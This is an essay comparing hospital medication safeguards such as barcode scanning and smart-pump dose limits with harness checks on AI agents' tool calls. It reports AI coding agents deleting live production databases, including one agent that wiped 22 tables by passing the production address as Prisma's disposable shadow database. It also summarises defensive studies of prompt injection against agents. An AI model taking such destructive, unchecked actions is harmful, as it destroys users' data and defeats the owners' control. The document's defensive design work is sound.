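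The British evaluation may clarify how much scanning itself contributes. Mahmoud and colleagues planned to observe 1,200 doses at each of three hospital organizations and to classify each of the system's warnings as spurious or as a response to a potential error. *The impact of Barcode Medication Administration on Patient Safety* (Mahmoud, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the team was still testing 13 hypotheses about when scanning helps and had no results yet on errors.

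### Why the nurse's belief is left out

Barcode scanning identifies the patient by the wristband, so the check does not depend on who the nurse thinks the patient is. Suppose two patients swap beds overnight, and a nurse still thinks Mr. Jones is in bed 4. The nurse could read the order carefully, find Jones's name on it and give the drug to the wrong man. Rereading the order would not help, because the nurse is mistaken about who is in the bed. A colleague who also remembers Mr. Jones in bed 4 would approve the dose too. Scanning the man's wristband would show that he is not Mr. Jones, because the wristband moved with him.

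Scanning may also make nurses check identity more often. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards in a British hospital. Nurses identified patients more often on the ward with scanning than on the ward without it, where they did so 74% of the time.

Barcode scanning works because the order and the wristband it compares have separate origins. A doctor wrote the order, and someone else put the wristband on the patient at admission, so a nurse's slip at the bedside changes neither. The comparison fails if one earlier error affects both. For example, if a clerk admits a patient under another person's record, the wristband and the orders will match even though both are wrong for that patient.

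### The same check for an agent

A target check for an agent needs the same two ingredients. One is an identity that the harness reads from the resource itself, such as a file's permanent identifier or the environment label on a database. The other is a record of the task that the model did not write. The harness allows the call only if

identifier(resource) = identifier(task) **and** environment(resource) = environment(task)

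The harness could have stopped the agent from deleting the finished March report if the user had selected the draft from a list instead of describing it in words. The application could then have stored the selected file's identifier, say `f_301`, where the model could read it but not change it. When the model tried to delete `/reports/march_final.docx`, the harness would have looked up that path, found `f_302`, and blocked the deletion because the identifiers didn't match. The same check would stop the agent from deleting the April draft, which a rule that permits deleting any file with "draft" in its name would allow.

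The check becomes much weaker if the model writes the record. For example, a developer might have the model first turn the user's request into a structured task with a field for the file to delete. If the model confuses the two files at that stage, it will write `f_302` in both the record and the call, and the harness will find a match. The check also passes if the user selects the wrong file, just as a barcode scan passes when the order itself is wrong.

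Many websites protect against accidental deletion by asking the user to type the resource's name. Typing the name draws attention to it, which can help someone who meant to delete `shop-test` but clicked on `shop-live`. It does much less for someone who is wrong about what `shop-live` contains. Agents often make this second kind of error. If an agent has mistaken `shop-live` for a leftover test database, it will type `shop-live` when asked and pass the check. It can copy the name from its input without looking at the database again.

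A better prompt would ask for something that a mistaken model would get wrong. A deletion tool could require the model to state which environment it expects the resource to belong to, then compare the answer with the resource's label. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. If Railway's API had required an expected environment, the agent would presumably have written "staging", and the API would have rejected the request because the resource was labeled "production".

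This works even though the model supplies one of the two labels being compared, because the other comes from the resource. But it works only on the first attempt if the refusal reveals the correct label, since the model can then repeat the call with "production" filled in. The tool should therefore send the refusal to the user and not accept a second attempt. The method also cannot stop a model from deleting production data on purpose.

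### A production database in a test database's place

In late July 2026, a developer's coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, erased a personal website's live Supabase-hosted database within about ten minutes. The developer described the loss on Reddit. The fullest published account is a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), whose title quotes the agent.

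The developer had asked the agent to rework some of the site's pages and had let it run commands and repair the database's structure. For the repair, the agent used Prisma, a program that manages database changes, each stored as a file called a migration. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, an article on Prisma's own blog, Madden (2026) explains that older versions planned new migrations using a second, disposable "shadow" database. At the start of each run, Prisma wiped the shadow database without asking and replayed all the earlier migrations in it. Prisma usually created this database itself, but hosting companies often don't allow that, so the user then had to supply the address of one.

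The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command for comparing two versions of a database's structure, and gave the production database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated migrations. The site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were not recreated at all because the old migrations did not include them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

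The published reports cannot settle whether the model took the production database for a test one or simply did not know that Prisma would wipe whatever address it received. A target check would have worked in either case:

1. Each database has a label that the agent cannot change. The live database's label is `production`, and any database meant for wiping has the label `disposable`.
2. The agent runs the command with the production address in the shadow position.
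3. Before changing anything, Prisma connects to that address and reads the label.
4. The shadow position requires `disposable`. Prisma finds `production`, stops and reports the mismatch.
5. If Prisma finds no label, it stops as well.

The fifth step matters because most databases today have no such label. Developers would have to label every shadow database before they could use it, but this is a small burden when the program is about to erase everything at an address.

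A check on the task's environment alone would have missed this error. The developer wanted the live site repaired, so production was a legitimate target for the task as a whole and was wrong only as the shadow database. Each argument that names a resource therefore needs its own condition, based on what the command will do to that resource. A list of forbidden commands would probably have missed the error too, because a command called `diff` sounds as though it only compares things. Prisma's documentation warned users not to give the same address for the main and shadow databases. Software could enforce that rule by comparing the two addresses, but one database can have several addresses, so reading a label is more reliable.

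Prisma 8, the version that Madden's article promotes, has no shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure without connecting to any database, so there is no shadow address to get wrong. This resembles the electronic record that eliminated transcription errors, and it is a stronger safeguard than a label check.

The new version also checks the target. Each database stores a marker showing which version of the structure it has, and each migration declares the version it starts from. If the two differ, Prisma does not run the migration. Madden says that this stops a migration sent to the wrong address, but it does so only if the wrong database has a different structure. A staging database often has exactly the same structure as production, in which case a migration meant for staging would also run on production. The marker can't distinguish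 between environments with the same structure, much as a drug's barcode can't show which patient the drug is for.

### Checking the values in a call

Agent software commonly checks which tool a model calls but not the values the model passes to it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three widely used packages: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks whether the values in a call are permitted before running it. They may verify that an account number is text, for example, but not that it is an account the business pays.

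Mellafe Zuvic proposes a program called ScopeGate to defend against attackers who plant instructions in emails or web pages that an agent reads. ScopeGate sits between the model and the tools and puts each call through five stages. Ordinary code makes the decision, without a language model. ScopeGate applies equally to accidents because it checks only the call, not why the model made it.

| Stage | Condition for going ahead | An accident that still passes |
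|---|---|---|
| Tool | The policy lists the tool | The agent uses a permitted tool when it should not |
| Argument values | Each restricted argument is on a list of approved values | The agent pays the wrong one of two approved accounts |
| Amount | The sum is a finite number between zero and a ceiling | The agent pays a wrong sum below the ceiling |
| Repeat requests | The request has a key that the model did not supply | The harness issues a new key for a repeated payment |
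| Default | Every earlier stage passed and the check itself did not fail | None beyond those above |

The fourth stage relies on a common practice among payment services, which make a payment only once if they receive two requests with the same key. This protects a business when an agent gets no reply and tries again. ScopeGate only makes sure that a key is present, so the protection depends on the harness reusing the key for the same payment.

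Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even when someone drafts it in advance. An operator writes the lists and ceilings, which stay fixed throughout the conversation. ClawGuard would not meet this standard because a model drafts its rules.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. With LangChain's default settings, the call changed the account in a simulated payment system. With ScopeGate in place, the same call failed at the second stage because the attacker's account was not on the list. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 calls in a set designed to evade it, for instance by using invisible characters in an account name. In a further test, another model made 29 unauthorized attempts and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal, but none succeeded.

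The set of 48 calls had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which refused a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Programming languages have a special value, NaN, for results that are not numbers. Checking whether NaN is greater than the ceiling returns false, so the payment went through. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number within the range. A target check should likewise proceed only if the database is labelled disposable, because a check that refuses only databases labelled production lets an unlabelled one through.

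The evidence that ScopeGate allows legitimate calls is much weaker. It blocked none of the ten legitimate calls in the main test, but a gate that blocked one legitimate call in five would still let all ten through about 11% of the time. All the payments were simulated, and the same person designed the gate and the tests.

ScopeGate's main limit for preventing accidents is that its lists describe only what is acceptable in general. Suppose a business pays 40 suppliers, and an agent with an invoice from one of them sends the money to another. Both accounts are on the list, so the payment goes ahead. A hospital would have the same problem if its scanners checked only that the hospital stocked the drug. A bedside scan is more useful because it compares the drug with this patient's order.

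### Asking a model to judge the match

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, try to check each call against the particular request behind it, without requiring anyone to write a structured order. Before each call, a language model receives the user's request, the tool's description, the proposed arguments and the results of earlier calls. It then answers five questions by choosing from fixed lists of answers:

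- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the request clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
- Is the risk high or low?
- Does this tool serve the request directly, as a necessary first step, as an optional extra or not at all?
- Do the arguments fit the request?

Ordinary code applies nine rules to the answers in order, and the first rule that matches determines whether the call goes ahead. The code blocks any call whose tool or arguments do not fit the request, and any risky call when the request is ambiguous or the tool is optional. Of the remaining calls, it allows those that are low-risk or both clear and necessary, and blocks the rest.

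In one test, a user asks an agent to return an overpayment to a friend and gives the friend's account number. The agent needs the tool for sending money, so a rule that only restricts tools could not block a wrong transfer without also blocking the correct one. MetaPermit's model compares the account in the call with the one in the request, and the code blocks the transfer if the model reports a mismatch. ScopeGate could do this only if an operator had listed that friend's account in advance.

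Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on 7,545 cases in which planted text tried to redirect an agent. With the model Qwen3-235B, the share of successful attacks fell from 26% to zero, but the agent also completed fewer of its tasks, 50% compared with 62% without a safeguard. It did better on office tasks with MetaPermit, but its completion rate on open-ended tasks involving GitHub fell from 69% to 19%. In these open-ended tasks, the agent has to discover what to act on as it goes, so the user's request often does not contain the right arguments.

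Explaining each refusal helped the agent complete some of the tasks it would otherwise have failed. In 70 cases where MetaPermit had refused a call, the agent completed 60% of the tasks when told which condition had failed, and 53% when told only that the call was denied.

MetaPermit's fixed rules make it more consistent than a model that only answers "permit" or "deny", but it is still far less consistent than a barcode scanner, which should give the same result every time it reads the same wristband. Ma and colleagues ran 50 identical queries 20 times each. MetaPermit reached the same verdict all 20 times for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% for a model deciding alone. Its five answers were all identical across the 20 runs for only 6% of the queries.

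MetaPermit also does not read anything from the resource, so its model receives the address in a call but not the label on the database at that address. In the July case, it would have received a request to repair a website's database and a command that appears to compare two structures. It could easily have rated the call as low-risk and its arguments as reasonable, and the rules would then have allowed it. In the tests, the same model served as both the agent and the judge, so an error about what Prisma does with a shadow database could have affected both.

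A bedside scan can check for an exact match to a specific dose because a doctor has already written a structured order for it. Some agent tasks begin with something similar, such as a support ticket that contains an account number or a file that the user has selected. In those cases, ordinary code can compare the identifiers without a model to judge the match. An agent asked to find out why a website is slow has no such order, since nobody yet knows which file or setting is at fault. The user can still limit the agent's changes to staging beforehand. Once the agent has found the cause, a person can approve a specific change to production, and that approval can serve as the order for the next check.

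## Dose limits in infusion pumps, and numerical limits on agents

In the earlier heparin example, the nurse types 80 into the pump instead of 8, an error that neither a scanner nor a connector can catch. Smart pumps, the main safeguard against such errors, check each programmed dose against a drug library, the hospital's own list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits.

### From the keypad to the limit

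To start an infusion, the nurse selects the drug and its concentration from the library, enters the patient's weight if the dose depends on it, and enters the rate in milliliters per hour. The pump then calculates the dose:

dose = rate × concentration ÷ weight

If the dose is below the soft limit, the infusion starts. If it is between the soft and hard limits, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can dismiss. If it is above the hard limit, the infusion cannot start until the nurse enters a lower dose. According to a Joint Commission safety alert, hospitals can store separate limits for each care area or patient population, since an ordinary adult dose could kill a newborn.

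Suppose a patient should receive dose *d*, the limit is *L*, and an error multiplies the dose by *k*. The pump catches the error only if *kd* > *L*, or *k* > *L*/*d*. The limit must be above the highest dose any patient normally needs, so patients on low doses get the least protection.

Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested dose limits at a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki before the unit switched them on. They set each soft limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose. For the painkiller fentanyl, the highest usual dose for full-term babies is 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour (µg/kg/h), so the limit was 2.2. If a baby should get 1 µg/kg/h and a nurse programs 2, the pump gives no warning, but if the nurse programs 10, it does. For a baby who should get 0.5 µg/kg/h, the pump warns only if the programmed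 dose is more than 4.4 times the intended one.

The researchers programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, with errors modelled on incident reports from the unit. The usual doses set off no warnings. The errors gave these results:

| Error | Test cases | Cases with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the right rate | 32 | 32 |
| Five times the right rate | 32 | 26 |
| Twice the right rate | 32 | 12 |
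| Another drug's rate | 98 | 24 |

The pump can catch smaller errors when a drug's normal doses vary less. Normal dopamine doses vary widely, so the limit was 16.5 µg/kg/min, and a baby who should have received 2 µg/kg/min could get five times as much without a warning. Doses of a heparin solution used to keep lines open vary little, and the pump caught even the twofold errors.

The dose limits missed most mix-ups between drugs because the wrong rate was often a normal one. The 1 kg baby, for example, receives fentanyl at 0.2 mL per hour and dopamine at 0.3 mL per hour. If a nurse swaps the two rates, the baby gets 50% more fentanyl than intended and a third less dopamine. Both doses are within limits, so neither pump gives a warning.

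Selecting the wrong drug is worse, because the pump then applies the wrong limits. Suppose a nurse selects dopamine and programs 0.6 mL per hour, which is right for dopamine, but loads a syringe of fentanyl at 10 µg/mL. Dopamine's limit for this baby is 0.99 mL per hour, so the infusion starts. The baby receives 6 µg/kg/h of fentanyl, nearly three times fentanyl's own limit. ECRI's *ISMP issues revised and expanded guidelines* quotes an ISMP director who says that the wrong library entry is easy to choose and that this is a frequent cause of pump errors.

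A wrong weight has a similar effect. If a nurse enters 3.5 kg for the 1 kg baby, the highest rate that the pump accepts without a warning is 3.5 times as high as it should be.

### Three years of pump records

In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) studied nurses' use of such limits on patients, using records of more than 370,000 infusion starts in the neonatal intensive care unit of Cincinnati Children's Hospital from 2014 to 2016.

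Nurses tried to exceed a hard maximum 160 times, in the worst case by a factor of 29, and the pumps blocked every attempt. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be true discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had probably raised the rate on purpose to fill new tubing with the drug faster. The errors among the blocked attempts included misplaced decimal points and confusion between two drugs running at once. If that small sample is typical, the hard limits stopped about 120 errors in three years.

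The soft maximum limits produced 10,168 warnings. Nurses overrode 8,075 of them, or 79%, and cancelled or reprogrammed the infusion after the other 2,093. Soft limits led to 13 times as many changes as hard limits did. Melton and colleagues think these changes probably reflect real errors, since a nurse who sees nothing wrong usually overrides the warning. They could not confirm this or determine how many of the overridden doses were wrong.

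Many of the overrides were probably correct. Warnings clustered around a few babies who needed far more of a drug than usual, most often painkillers and sedatives at the end of life. In one month, a single patient accounted for three quarters of the unit's warnings. But a nurse who has correctly dismissed hundreds of warnings for one baby may also dismiss a warning about a real error. Nurses overrode 71% of all warnings in 2014 and 76% in 2016. The researchers suggest that nurses may have become less sensitive to warnings, though the change is small.

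About 40% of the drugs and fluids in the library had no hard maximum, and nurses ran 13% of infusions in basic mode, which bypasses the library. A nurse who hits a hard limit can also cancel and start again in basic mode, so blocking an attempt does not always prevent an overdose.

### How often staff dismiss warnings

Elsewhere, staff dismiss even more warnings. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit warnings and 97.8% of the warnings that appear when someone changes the current rate by a large percentage. On average, there was one alert for every three infusions that used the pump's drug library. The researchers all work for Baxter, which makes pumps, but they had little reason to exaggerate how often customers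 dismiss its warnings.

Souza and colleagues also counted "good catches", the alerts that led someone to reprogram a pump. Hard limits accounted for 68% of these. That percentage is little evidence of how useful hard limits are, because the count automatically includes every hard stop, whether or not the original dose was a mistake.

The size of the attempted dose is a better guide to whether a block stopped a slip or a deliberate decision. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,589 hard-limit blocks and 9,995 overrides in five intensive care units in Bogotá in 2023. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the hard limit was 0.8 µg/kg/min, and blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280. The highest attempt was 350 times the limit and was surely a slip, but an attempt at 0.9 could easily have been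 a deliberate decision for a very sick patient. The units also recorded 735 blocks for the sedative midazolam but only 591 midazolam infusions. Many of those blocks must have been repeated attempts, and some were probably for doses that staff thought the patient needed.

Hospitals can reduce unnecessary warnings by raising soft limits, but they then miss more small errors. In Cincinnati, many morphine warnings were for doses only 20% above the soft limit. With the Helsinki figures, a fentanyl limit of 3 µg/kg/h instead of 2.2 would still catch every tenfold error, because ten times the lowest usual dose is 5 µg/kg/h. But it would miss a fivefold error at the lowest usual dose (2.5 µg/kg/h), which the old limit caught. Raising the limit is worthwhile if nurses would start dismissing all warnings because of the extra ones.

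### Why English hospitals saw no difference

Observational research in England found no sign that smart pumps reduce errors overall. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018), trained observers compared 2,008 infusions at 16 hospital trusts with the orders and local policies. They found errors in 10.3% of infusions on smart pumps and 10.8% of those on other pumps. Errors were twice as common, at 21.5%, when staff let the fluid drip in by gravity instead of using a pump.

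One reason is that dose limits are irrelevant to most of the errors the observers found. Of 240 errors, 75 were infusions that nobody had ordered, such as fluid for flushing a line. Others were expired drugs, wrong fluids and late starts. Only 84 involved a wrong rate or dose, and many of those were presumably too small to exceed a limit. Nearly a third of the rate errors occurred in gravity infusions, which don't use a pump. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the protocol for this research, describes an earlier survey by Husch and colleagues that found 37 rate errors and 14 wrong drugs at one hospital. Husch and colleagues estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented one of these errors.

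The smart pumps also checked only 56% of the 640 infusions they delivered. The library had no suitable entry for a third of the infusions, and staff used it for 356 of the remaining 424.

The comparison is also imprecise, and Lyons and colleagues note that they did not design the study to detect a difference between pumps. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rate, from 3.4 percentage points lower with smart pumps to 2.4 points higher. Smart pumps could therefore reduce errors by almost a third, or increase them. They may also have been more common on wards with more complicated infusions.

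The English results are compatible with those from Cincinnati. The neonatal unit had one hard-limit block for roughly every 2,300 infusion starts. At that rate, 640 infusions would produce about 0.3 blocks, so the English observers would probably not have seen a difference even if hard limits stopped every extreme overdose. Hard limits seem to prevent rare, very large overdoses but to do little about the small errors that make up most of the total.

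Earlier research had similar findings. Kuitunen, Niittynen and colleagues (2020), in *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals*, reviewed 46 studies of safeguards for intravenous drugs. Citing five of these, they concluded that smart pumps are unlikely to reduce intravenous errors, with or without hard limits. An earlier review among the 46 was more favorable, listing intercepted errors as a benefit of smart pumps, though it also listed overridden soft-limit warnings as a problem. In studies without a comparison group, between 4.8% and 14% of soft-limit warnings led staff to avert an error. One hospital reported 73% fewer errors, but it had introduced standard concentrations and new labels along with the pumps, so how much the pumps contributed is unknown.

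### Programming the pump from the order

A twofold error is hard to catch because the pump compares the dose with the range for all patients. If it had this patient's order, it could use the exact number. Some hospitals now connect their pumps to the electronic record to make this possible. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, describe how this works at Parkview Health, a group of 11 hospitals in the American Midwest:

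1. A doctor enters the order and a pharmacist approves it.
2. At the bedside, the nurse scans a barcode.
3. The record sends the drug, dose and rate to the right channel of the pump.
4. The nurse reviews the numbers on the pump's screen and accepts them.

With automatic programming, the nurse no longer types the rate and so can't type 80 instead of 8. It cuts keystrokes by about 86%, according to research that Giuliano and colleagues cite. It also prevents the swapped rates in the Helsinki example, because each order goes to its own channel. But if the doctor orders the wrong dose, the pump receives the wrong number, and only the library's limits or an attentive nurse can stop it.

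At Parkview, manual overrides fell from 2.6% before the program to 0.36% in October 2022. Parkview also trained its nurses in simulations, appointed a nurse to monitor the pumps full time and retrained people who often bypassed the library. Any of these measures could have reduced overrides, and there was no comparison group.

This weakness is general. Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, searched for studies of connected pumps in real hospitals and found five. All five compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, and the reviewers rated them all at serious risk of bias. The studies mostly measured things like library use and completeness of records instead of harm to patients. Automatic programming very plausibly prevents typing errors, but nobody has measured well how many.

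The connection can also fail. After a software upgrade at Parkview, orders stopped filling in the rate, and automatic programming failed more than 900 times in two weeks. Staff reported the problem, but the hospital initially dismissed the upgrade as a cause, until pump records showed the number of failures. Parkview's nurses also still program pumps by hand during resuscitation and other emergencies, when errors are probably more likely. The library's limits are still useful in both situations.

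### A pump that the patient controls

After surgery, many patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button on a pump that limits how much they can get. *Ethnicity and OPRM variant independently predict pain perception and patient-controlled analgesia usage* reports typical settings. A press delivered 1 mg of morphine, further presses had no effect for five minutes, and the patient could receive at most 10 mg in an hour.

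Each of the three limits restricts something the others don't. If the pump limited only the size of a dose, a patient who pressed once a minute would get 60 mg in an hour. The five-minute interval between doses, called a lockout, reduces that to 12 mg, and the hourly maximum reduces it to 10 mg. An hourly maximum alone would let the patient take all 10 mg within a few minutes.

*A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)* explains that the lockout gives each dose time to work before the patient can take another. If the lockout is too long, the patient stays in pain. The pump in that study adjusts the interval to the patient's condition. When the patient's oxygen level or pulse crosses a safety threshold, the pump pauses, then restarts with a longer lockout.

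The German article *Safety and monitoring of patient-controlled intravenous analgesia* mentions another argument for the safety of these pumps, which is that a patient who has had too much opioid becomes drowsy and stops pressing the button, so the overdose stops growing. An AI agent has no equivalent safeguard. If a fault makes it repeat a harmful call, the repetition does not impair its ability to continue, so a limit outside the agent has to stop it.

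The limits protect against a patient who presses too often but not against a nurse who misprograms the pump. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* cites records of 82,698 children, of whom 0.19% experienced an error involving the pump, mostly because someone had misprogrammed it. One such error can defeat all three limits. If a nurse enters a concentration of 1 mg of morphine per milliliter when the syringe contains 5 mg per milliliter, each press delivers 5 mg and the hourly maximum becomes 50 mg.

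### Per action, per period and in total

Agents need the same combination of limits, because many small permitted actions can add up to a large one. An agent that may delete at most 20 files per call can delete 10,000 files in 500 calls. ScopeGate's payment ceiling has this gap, since it applies to one payment at a time.

A limit per action stops a single huge error, such as an extra zero in a payment. A limit per period slows a repeated error, so someone has time to notice it. A limit on the total caps the damage if nobody notices. An agent limited to 50 emails an hour can still send 8,400 in a week, but a total limit of 200 for the task stops it after four hours at full speed.

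A limit on an agent's actions should apply to a moving period, such as the last 60 minutes. If the count resets at the start of each clock hour, an agent limited to 50 emails an hour can send 50 at 9:59 and another 50 at 10:00.

It is easy to count the wrong thing:

| Quantity | A count that misses harm | A better count |
|---|---|---|
| Rows changed in a database | Commands run, because one command can change every row | Rows that the database reports as changed |
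| Files deleted | Calls to the deletion tool, because one call can remove a whole folder | Every file inside the folder |
| Money spent | Completed payments, because others may be on their way | Completed and pending payments together |
| Messages sent | Messages, because one can go to a list of 5,000 people | Recipients |
| Running time | Time the model spends, because commands can keep running in the background | Time until every process has stopped |

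A limit on running time mainly prevents wasted money and endless loops. It does little to prevent sudden damage, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. When time runs out, the harness should stop the agent between actions, because stopping it halfway through a database change could leave the data inconsistent.

MySQL, a widely used database, has a safe-updates mode that guards against a common mistake. Someone who means to type `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE id = 4182` but leaves out the `WHERE` clause deletes every booking. In safe-updates mode, MySQL rejects a command to update or delete rows unless the command selects them through an indexed column, such as `id`, or states a maximum number of rows.

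Safe-updates mode catches the forgotten condition, but it does not reliably limit the number of rows affected. The condition `id > 0` satisfies the rule but can still match every booking, and the mode does not cover `DROP TABLE`, which removes the whole table. Anyone connected to the database can also turn the mode off for their own session with one command, so it is a soft limit for an agent that can run any database command.

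A harness can enforce a hard limit on how many database rows an agent changes by running the change inside a transaction, which lets the database undo it. The harness checks how many rows changed and makes the change permanent only if the number is under the limit. For this to work, the agent must have no other way to reach the database, and its credential should not permit it to drop tables.

Payments are easier to limit from outside the agent. A business can give an agent a virtual payment card with limits per purchase, per month and over the card's lifetime. The card issuer enforces these limits, so an error in the agent or its harness cannot raise them. A prepaid balance is simpler still, because an agent given $200 cannot spend more than that. Neither method prevents the agent from spending the allowed amount on the wrong thing.

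### Allow, prompt or deny

A harness can treat a number the way a smart pump treats a dose. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, describe a harness that gives every tool call one of three outcomes:

| Agentao's outcome | What happens to the call | Equivalent in a smart pump |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It runs | The dose is below both limits |
| Prompt | It waits for a person to confirm | The dose is above the soft limit |
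| Deny | It does not run, and the model receives a message explaining this | The dose is above the hard limit |

Ordinary code chooses the outcome by checking rules in a fixed order. It runs the built-in safety checks first, then blocks any change if the agent is in read-only mode, then applies the prohibitions for the particular run, the host application's rules, and the rules of the chosen permission mode. The first rule that matches decides the outcome. If none matches, the tool's default setting determines whether to ask for confirmation. The order matters because if a rule that allows all refunds comes before one that asks for confirmation of large refunds, the second rule never takes effect. An allow rule can't override a prohibition for the particular run in this way, because the code checks those prohibitions before any rule that can allow a call.

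Rules can test a call's arguments and the state of the run, so a developer could write one that denies a refund if it would take the day's total over $5,000. But this rule can fail under the published procedure, because a model can propose several calls at once, and Agentao decides on all of them before it runs any or updates its state. If the total so far is $4,000 and the model proposes ten refunds of $900, each one fits under the cap when the code checks it, and the total reaches $13,000. To prevent this, the harness should add each refund to the total as soon as it approves it.

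Agentao also limits how many turns the model can take in a run. That limit has a similar weakness, since each turn can contain many tool calls. A developer who wants to limit deletions therefore has to count them rather than turns.

A numerical limit is reliable only if the number it checks comes from a reliable source. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an agent answers customer support requests, and Agentao lets it send a reply if the call's confidence value is at least 0.9. The model supplies that value itself, so this limit is as weak as the argument `"confirm": true`. The size of a refund is safer to limit, because the payment service will pay exactly the amount that the code has checked.

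Soft limits also need someone to respond to them. In another example from Jin and colleagues, an agent writes a digest on a schedule with nobody watching. They recommend deciding in advance what such an agent may do, and having the run fail visibly if it is denied an action or reaches its turn limit. For an unattended run, a developer has to make every soft limit hard or remove it. Jin and colleagues present these examples as illustrations and did not measure how many errors Agentao prevents or how often it blocks legitimate work.

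### Setting a cap from a log

The Helsinki method of setting limits also works for agents. Suppose the theater from the earlier example lets an agent refund tickets, and its log covers 200 days. On 199 of those days, single refunds ranged from $15 to $240 and were typically $60, and the highest daily total was $2,000. On the remaining day, the theater cancelled a performance and refunded $18,000.

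The theater has to decide what counts as normal. It leaves out the cancellation, which was legitimate but unusual. Someone should also check the rest of the log for errors. If the agent once refunded a customer twice and nobody noticed, a cap based on that day would permit the same error again.

**Soft limits should be just above normal use.** If they are set at 1.1 times the highest normal values, the harness asks a member of staff to confirm any refund above $264, and any refund that takes the day's total above $2,200. If future days resemble past ones, a given day's total has a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding the highest of the previous 199, and a smaller chance of exceeding it by 10%. Staff would therefore rarely see the daily warning, which makes them less likely to dismiss it out of habit.

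**Hard limits should be based on what could never be correct.** They can't be taken from the log, because a legitimate refund may be larger than any so far. If the theater sells at most ten tickets per booking, at up to $120 each, no correct refund exceeds $1,200. The theater sets the daily cap at $5,000, based on how much it could afford to lose. After a cancelled performance, a manager has to raise that cap for the day.

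**Test the limits with deliberate errors.** The theater can replay the log with altered amounts before the limits go live, as Kuitunen and colleagues did with their imaginary babies:

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent doubles a $60 refund | $120 goes through |
| The agent adds a zero to a $60 refund | The harness asks staff about $600 |
| The agent adds a zero to a $15 refund | $150 goes through |
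| The agent enters cents as dollars | The harness blocks every such refund, since even $15 becomes $1,500 |
| The agent repeats a $60 refund in a loop | The harness asks staff at the 37th refund and blocks the 84th |

The last row assumes that the loop starts before any other refund that day and that staff wrongly approve every request. The theater then loses almost $5,000. Without a daily cap it could lose far more, because each $60 refund is well below the per-refund limit.

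The doubled refund gets past the limit for the same reason as the twofold fentanyl error, since $120 is a normal amount for some other customer. A tighter general limit would interrupt staff over many correct refunds. The theater can do better by having the harness look up the booking and block any refund larger than what the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds. That limit is specific to each customer, like a dose taken from the patient's own order. It blocks the doubled refund if the customer paid only $60, and it stops the loop at the second refund.

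## Dry runs, previews and delayed deletion

The theater's harness can check a refund against the booking because a refund pays one customer one amount. The effects of other calls are harder to predict from the call itself. A request to delete a folder does not show how many files the folder holds, and a small change to a database's settings may require deleting the database and building a new one. A preview shows an action's expected effects before it happens, which gives someone a chance to catch an error that nobody wrote a rule for.

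Many tools offer a dry run, which should report what a command would do without doing it. But products use the term for very different checks, some of which don't predict the command's effects at all.

### What a dry run checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual servers through EC2, whose commands accept a `DryRun` option. According to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*, a call with this option checks authorization without carrying out the operation. If an agent asks to terminate a server, EC2 returns `DryRunOperation` when the agent has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` when it doesn't. AWS recommends the option for testing permissions, and it works well for that, but it can't catch a wrong target. An agent that has permission to terminate both the theater's live ticket server and a test copy gets the same result for each. A user who takes that result to mean the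 command is safe would be better off without the option.

Checking whether a command is well formed is useful but has a similar limit, because a correctly written command to delete the wrong folder still passes. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that examines typed commands before they run. Across 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

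Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, can simulate a change without making it. Every change request goes through a central server. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-576* (2018) explains that the server processes a dry-run request almost as usual. It fills in missing settings, applies the organization's rules, merges the change with what already exists and returns the result, but does not store it. Some of those rules run in outside programs, which might have side effects. The server therefore rejects a dry run unless all of those programs have declared that they have no side effects in this mode, according to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019).

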